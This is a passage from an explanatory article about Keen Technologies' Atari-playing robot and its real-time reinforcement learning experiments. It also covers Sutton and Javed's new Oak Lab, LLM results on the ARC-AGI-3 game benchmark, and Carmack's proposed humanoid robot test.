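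The last fix was a software check that Javed and colleagues call a reflex. It continually monitors each motor's current, and if the current exceeds 1,200 milliamps, it commands the motor to stay where it is and cuts its power for a millisecond. After this fix, the robot ran for weeks on one joystick without significant wear. In the published acknowledgements, Javed and colleagues also thank two people for finding a weak spot in a part that "repeatedly broke".

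A small unit with a screen, the Atari Devbox, replaced the console. It runs the Arcade Learning Environment on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, and reads the joystick's wires. It also removes the score-reading problem by showing two tags beside the game. One shows whether the latest reward was 1, 0 or −1, and the other changes whenever a new reward arrives, so the agent can count two identical rewards in quick succession separately. This makes the experiments far more dependable, but the agent no longer has to find its reward in the picture of the game.

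The robot's purchased parts cost about $400, and Javed and colleagues say the whole system costs under $1,000. That total evidently excludes the computer, since the Framework desktop they used costs more than $1,000 by itself. Keen open-sourced the work, as Carmack had promised, and the paper links to the code on GitHub and to step-by-step building instructions for both devices. Javed and colleagues believe theirs is the first robotic platform that is both affordable and durable. *The Open Ant* (2026) followed in July with another open-source robot for RL research and experiments designed to show learning within an hour.

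The Devbox measured latency by displaying a tag that stood for a particular action and timing how long the robot took to move the joystick to the matching position. Most movements took about 165 milliseconds, and a few took less. This includes delays from the screen, camera, image processing and motors, but not the time the agent's network needs to choose an action. Javed and colleagues call this latency comparable to human reaction times. Firoiu and colleagues put the average person's reaction time at about 250 milliseconds and treated 200 as the lowest plausible figure, so the hardware alone is somewhat quicker than a person.

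### Six games in 145 hours

The learning algorithm is a fairly conventional value-learning agent with a replay buffer, adapted to handle delay. It follows Travnik and colleagues in acting first and learning afterwards. Its network receives a smoothed camera image and a running average of its recent actions, a remedy suggested by the trouble with Atlantis. Each action is entered as a short code with separate parts for up and down, left and right, and fire, so the codes for "up" and "up-right" partly overlap.

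The agent also adds up the actual rewards over the next 12 camera frames before relying on its estimate of later rewards. At 30 frames a second, that window lasts 400 milliseconds, longer than the 165-millisecond delay. An action therefore has time to reach the game, and perhaps earn a reward, before the agent uses the estimate.

Javed and colleagues ran this agent on Pong, Seaquest, Ms. Pac-Man, Assault, Asterix and Kangaroo for five and a half hours each, and repeated every game at least four times with the same settings. The experiments took about 145 hours, and nobody had to intervene. The agent learned on all six games, with consistent results from run to run. Only Ms. Pac-Man was also among the eight games of 2025, so the paper can't confirm what Carmack said about the other seven.

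A run lasted 600,000 camera frames. The agent made a decision every two frames, for a total of 300,000, three times the Atari 100k allowance. However, it learned much less from each decision, making only one update for every two, a sixteenth of BBF's rate.

It is hard to judge how well the robot played. Every reward counts as 1 or −1, however many points the game awarded, so the plotted averages cannot be compared with human scores. Pong is an exception because each rally is worth one point anyway. The scale of the Pong plot ends below zero, so the agent lost more rallies than it won over the whole run, though it was playing better by the end. The paper contains no evidence of the human-level performance that Carmack had thought feasible. Keen also did not run BBF or EfficientZero on the robot, so Carmack's claim that such agents fail under real latency still rests on simulations.

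### Moving to an identical robot

The second experiment tested whether a skill learned on one robot would work on another. Javed and colleagues trained agents on each of the six games for six hours, froze their networks, and then ran them on the original robot and on a second one of the same design with its own joystick. The agents did worse on the second robot in all six games, and the gap was largest where timing mattered most. In Pong, the paddle moved the right way but kept narrowly missing the ball.

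It isn't clear which physical difference was responsible. The motors or joysticks may have differed slightly, and the builders also set the motor positions for each action by hand, so more careful calibration might have closed part of the gap. The cause may not matter much for a robot in ordinary use, since its parts will wear and eventually be replaced.

A follow-up tested whether continued learning would solve the problem. After six hours of learning Pong or Kangaroo, the agent moved to the other robot and kept learning. Its performance dropped at the switch and then improved. This supports Carmack's case for agents that never stop learning, but the experiment included only two or three runs per game. The agent also played the same game on both robots, so the experiment didn't test for catastrophic forgetting.

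Javed and colleagues suggest that agents trained in simulation could lose even more performance when moved to a real robot, and propose the comparison as future work. Their own result is weak evidence for this, because each agent had experienced only one robot. Developers who train in simulation often vary the conditions so that the agent can't depend on exact timing. The *Sim2Real* project did this for Pong, drawing its random delays from about 1,100 measurements of a real robot arm. Training took around 500 million steps, or more than six months of play at 30 steps a second. The agent then won on the physical robot by finding a spot where it hardly had to move.

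## How was the talk received, and how have its bets fared?

The press appears to have ignored the talk. A few bloggers wrote about it, but most of the public discussion took place on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, where the link to Carmack's slides and notes received 398 points within 13 hours. No prominent RL researcher outside Keen seems to have published a detailed reply, so the main objections come from anonymous commenters and can be judged only on their arguments. Two later developments matter more. Sutton and Javed left Keen in July 2026, and by the autumn LLMs could learn unfamiliar games that they had failed at in March.

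### What programmers made of it

Commenters liked Carmack's openness about his mistakes. One thought the notes were what a good engineer would leave for a colleague taking over the work.

Less charitable readers said Carmack was rediscovering what any RL course teaches. They were partly right, since forgetting, replay buffers and the drawbacks of random exploration are familiar subjects. Carmack's own colleagues had already published some of the less familiar findings. Sutton co-wrote the 2018 paper on agents' reaction times, and Modayil co-wrote the 2023 paper on plasticity loss in Atari games. But Carmack didn't present these problems as discoveries. In his notes for Keen Technologies, he calls loss of plasticity "a well known phenomenon". He was complaining that researchers know about such problems but keep using tests in which they hardly matter. Introductory courses also usually teach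 RL with an environment that waits for the agent to act, which is the habit he was criticising.

One commenter questioned why Keen insisted on real-time learning, arguing that some abilities may appear only with more computing than a machine can do between two decisions. Nobody knows how much computing a brain does, so Keen could have worked on learning efficiently first and on speed later. Another commenter answered that human reactions are too quick to involve more than about a hundred neurons in sequence, so the brain's method should run on modest hardware. But quick reactions limit only the number of consecutive steps. Billions of neurons work in parallel, and each may do a lot of computing by itself.

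The real-time requirement combines a limit on computing per decision with a delay before each action takes effect, and researchers can study the delay without the limit. Carmack points out that adding a delay to most RL software takes a couple of lines of code. The emulator can then still pause for as long as the agent needs. The commenter was probably right that the computing limit is a handicap at this stage. It may be why the agent on Keen's robot made only a sixteenth as many learning updates per decision as BBF. But an agent that learns very efficiently in a game without delay may be relying on actions that take effect at once, so dropping the delay as well would have been a mistake.

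Other readers argued that an agent that starts from nothing will never explore difficult games efficiently, and that pretraining on human knowledge is what makes them tractable. Carmack's notes contain a good example for their side. The Konami code is a sequence of ten button presses that gives the player extra lives or other help in some old console games. With four directions and two buttons to choose from, an agent pressing at random would need on average

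6¹⁰ ≈ 60.5 million presses

At fifteen presses a second, that takes about 47 days, and the agent gets no reward for getting the first nine right. Someone who has read about the code needs only ten presses. Montezuma's Revenge is a milder case because a person who sees a key on the screen already has a good idea what it is for.

Carmack's preferred remedy was artificial curiosity, rewarding an agent for finding something new as well as for scoring points. He speculated that a curious agent might teach itself to read the score. He also imagined leaving an agent alone with a collection of Atari games, where it would earn a reward for each new top-ten score and could switch games when it stopped improving. He wondered whether it should be able to "rage quit". These were ideas for experiments, and he conceded that on the hardest exploration games "it isn't clear we are on the right track".

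The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Carmack's abandoned television plan was a form of pretraining. He also complains that an agent that has mastered dozens of games still "plays like an idiot" in the next one. He wants agents to have prior knowledge, but to get it from their own experience. Javed accepted even ordinary pretraining when he and Sutton spoke to Sequoia Capital in 2026. He objected only that developers stop the learning afterwards.

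### Sutton and Javed leave Keen

Sutton announced on X on 13 July 2026 that he and Javed had left to start their own company, Oak Lab. He praised Carmack and Keen, and said he and Javed wanted to follow "a slightly different path toward understanding intelligence", according to Constantin's *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (2026).

Sutton gave a technical reason. In the post, quoted in BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, he wrote that Oak Lab shares Keen's belief in RL and in learning from experience while the agent runs. But he considers current deep learning "weak and inefficient". The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* quotes him calling for "fundamentally new ideas and a thorough reworking" before researchers build anything more ambitious on deep learning. By that standard, the agent on Keen's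 robot only tweaked existing methods, since it was a fairly conventional deep network with a replay buffer.

BetaKit reports that Oak Lab's algorithms learn without storing or replaying data. Carmack had doubted this streaming approach, but Sutton's quoted statements don't support the idea that their disagreement over it caused the split. Sutton had worked with Carmack for almost three years despite the disagreement, and Javed had been willing to use a replay buffer on the robot.

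The founders base their programme on what they call the big world hypothesis. They argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, partly because it contains many other agents. An agent's knowledge is therefore a rough approximation, which the agent has to keep adjusting to whatever part of the world it is in. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that simulations don't remove the need to adapt because they miss details such as friction and wear in a robot's motors. Keen's robot experiments are a small example, since agents trained on one machine played worse on a second of the same design.

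Oak Lab's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters (adjustable weights) that learns and plans on 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. Javed admitted that this is impossible today because merely storing that many parameters in memory would probably use more than 20 watts. Sutton's answer was that if computers become twice as efficient every 18 months, they improve about a hundredfold in ten years:

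2^(120/18) ≈ 102

An agent that needs 2,000 watts now would then need 20. The arithmetic is right, but the prediction depends on efficiency continuing to improve at that pace and on someone already being able to build the 2,000-watt version. Javed thinks it can be done with the right algorithms. He also expects results to get worse before they get better, which he thinks is why large laboratories with products to sell won't try.

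Keen lost its best-known scientist and the designer of the Robotroller about a month before the Montréal conference for which the team had written its robot paper. Neither Carmack nor the company appears to have said publicly what Keen will do without them.

### Can an LLM learn a game it has never seen?

In his notes for Keen Technologies, Carmack asked whether an LLM could "carefully learn how to perform well" in an environment absent from its training data. Success would trouble him, and he wrote that it would be "an important Bitter Lesson" even if the method were "grotesquely inefficient". "The Bitter Lesson" is a 2019 essay by Sutton, in which he argued that general methods that exploit more computing eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of the problem.

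The closest test is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar 2D games from the organisation ARC Prize. Players get no instructions and have to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all the games, but frontier models scored under 1% when ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in July, 99.95% for GPT-6 in September and 100% for GPT-6.2 in November. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon are also above 97%.

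GPT-6's near-perfect score depends on the setup. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted one also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, the strongest version of the model, scored 62.7% on the standard setup and up to 99.9% on the adapted one. The model's weights are the same in both, so the gap comes from how well it retains its earlier work, which makes a large difference even within a single game.

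GPT-6 Astra needed very little experience. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. On the adapted setup, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. That run cost $17,332, enough to pay people to attempt and complete more than 900 games at the rates ARC Prize paid its human testers. Carmack's guess about inefficiency was therefore right for computing but wrong for experience. Keen's agents, by contrast, run on a desktop computer but need hours of play to become even moderately good.

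The model learned by working out explicit rules. It kept notes in its own compact notation, recording where objects were, how they affected one another and which moves it planned next. ARC Prize also tried a setup called PRO-LONG, which let Astra write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra began with a program for finding routes, added others for combat and for moving patrols, and then wrote one that compared its predictions with what happened in the game.

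This is hard to reconcile with Sutton's remark to Sequoia Capital that there are "no instances" in AI of learning a model and then planning with it. EfficientZero had already done both on Atari in 2021. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to models that use abstractions the agent has discovered for itself. Astra's notation and programs arguably meet that condition too, at least within one game.

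So the answer to Carmack's question, as he worded it, is yes. Developers could have used the 25 demonstration games ARC Prize has published to make their models familiar with the format, but that would not have given the models the rules of the unpublished games that ARC Prize used for these scores.

The result is much weaker evidence about the problems Keen was working on. ARC Prize describes the games as turn-based and deterministic, two features Carmack disliked in standard Atari research. The model also receives each frame as text, according to OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, so it doesn't have to interpret a camera image. An agent on Keen's robot has about a fifteenth of a second to choose each action, while the ball keeps moving. The October 2026 paper on decision time noted that LLMs do better when a game pauses until they act.

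The same OpenAI page reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed using only images of the screen. That took impressive persistence, but the battles don't require quick reactions. The game is also a poor test of learning in an unseen environment, because fans have described all of it online in great detail.

The model also loses what it has learned when the game ends. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the consultancy Forrester, credits Astra with self-learning "for one session". The notes last for one environment, and the weights don't change. A developer could save the notes and return them to the model when it next played the same game. Carmack's proposed benchmark has no rule against that, so an LLM with good notes might do well on the part that measures forgetting, if it could play fast enough. Sutton would not count this as a solution, because he thinks an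 agent has to keep changing its weights to form new concepts.

Some companies keep updating the weights of their commercial models. Javed gave the example of Cursor, a programming tool whose makers, as he understands it, collect data from many users and update its autocomplete model in large batches. That fits Carmack's theory that big, mixed batches protect a network from forgetting. This method is less useful for a person who wants to teach a private copy something nobody else needs, or for a robot that has only a single stream of experience to learn from.

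### The humanoid robot test

In his notes, Carmack also suggests a "reality check" for anyone who thinks fully embodied AGI is close: asking "your dancing humanoid robot to pick up a joystick" and learn an obscure video game. Engineers can rehearse a dance with a robot, but to learn an obscure game it would have to find the screen, work out what counts as success and improve through practice, all with the delays of its own cameras and motors.

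Some Hacker News commenters asked why a robot should use a controller made for human hands when it could plug straight into the game. Others replied that robots meant to take over human jobs will have to use existing equipment. Holding the joystick is only part of the difficulty. Keen's machine has its motors fixed to the joystick, so it never has to pick anything up, but it still needed hours to learn.

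Keen's robot would fail the test, since it relies on special tags to find the screen and its rewards, and its six games are among the best studied in AI research. The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that working out the rules of an obscure game is no longer the hard part for the best LLMs. A humanoid would still have to combine that ability with fast, accurate control of a real joystick.

The remark shows that Carmack doubted that AGI in robots would arrive very soon after May 2025. It does not conflict with his 2023 estimate of a 60% chance of "signs of life" by 2030, since the first signs of general intelligence could appear well before a capable household robot.

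In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's Greg Brockman, who had once tried to recruit Carmack, said, "I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) objects that neither man defined AGI or gave a test for it. ARC Prize does not claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, even though the model nearly saturated ARC Prize's benchmark. An observer could at least see whether a machine passes Carmack's joystick challenge. But the challenge sets a higher bar than Keen's own goal of software that can learn any intellectual task, because such software wouldn't need hands.

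Carmack also seems to expect less upheaval from AI than many of his peers. In November 2025, D Magazine, a Dallas monthly, published an interview with him under a headline in which he predicts that AI "Won't Change the World as Much as People Think", according to the source list on the web page *John Carmack*. An editor may have chosen that wording. The headline is also about AI's effects, not its arrival date, so he could agree with it and still expect AGI around 2030.
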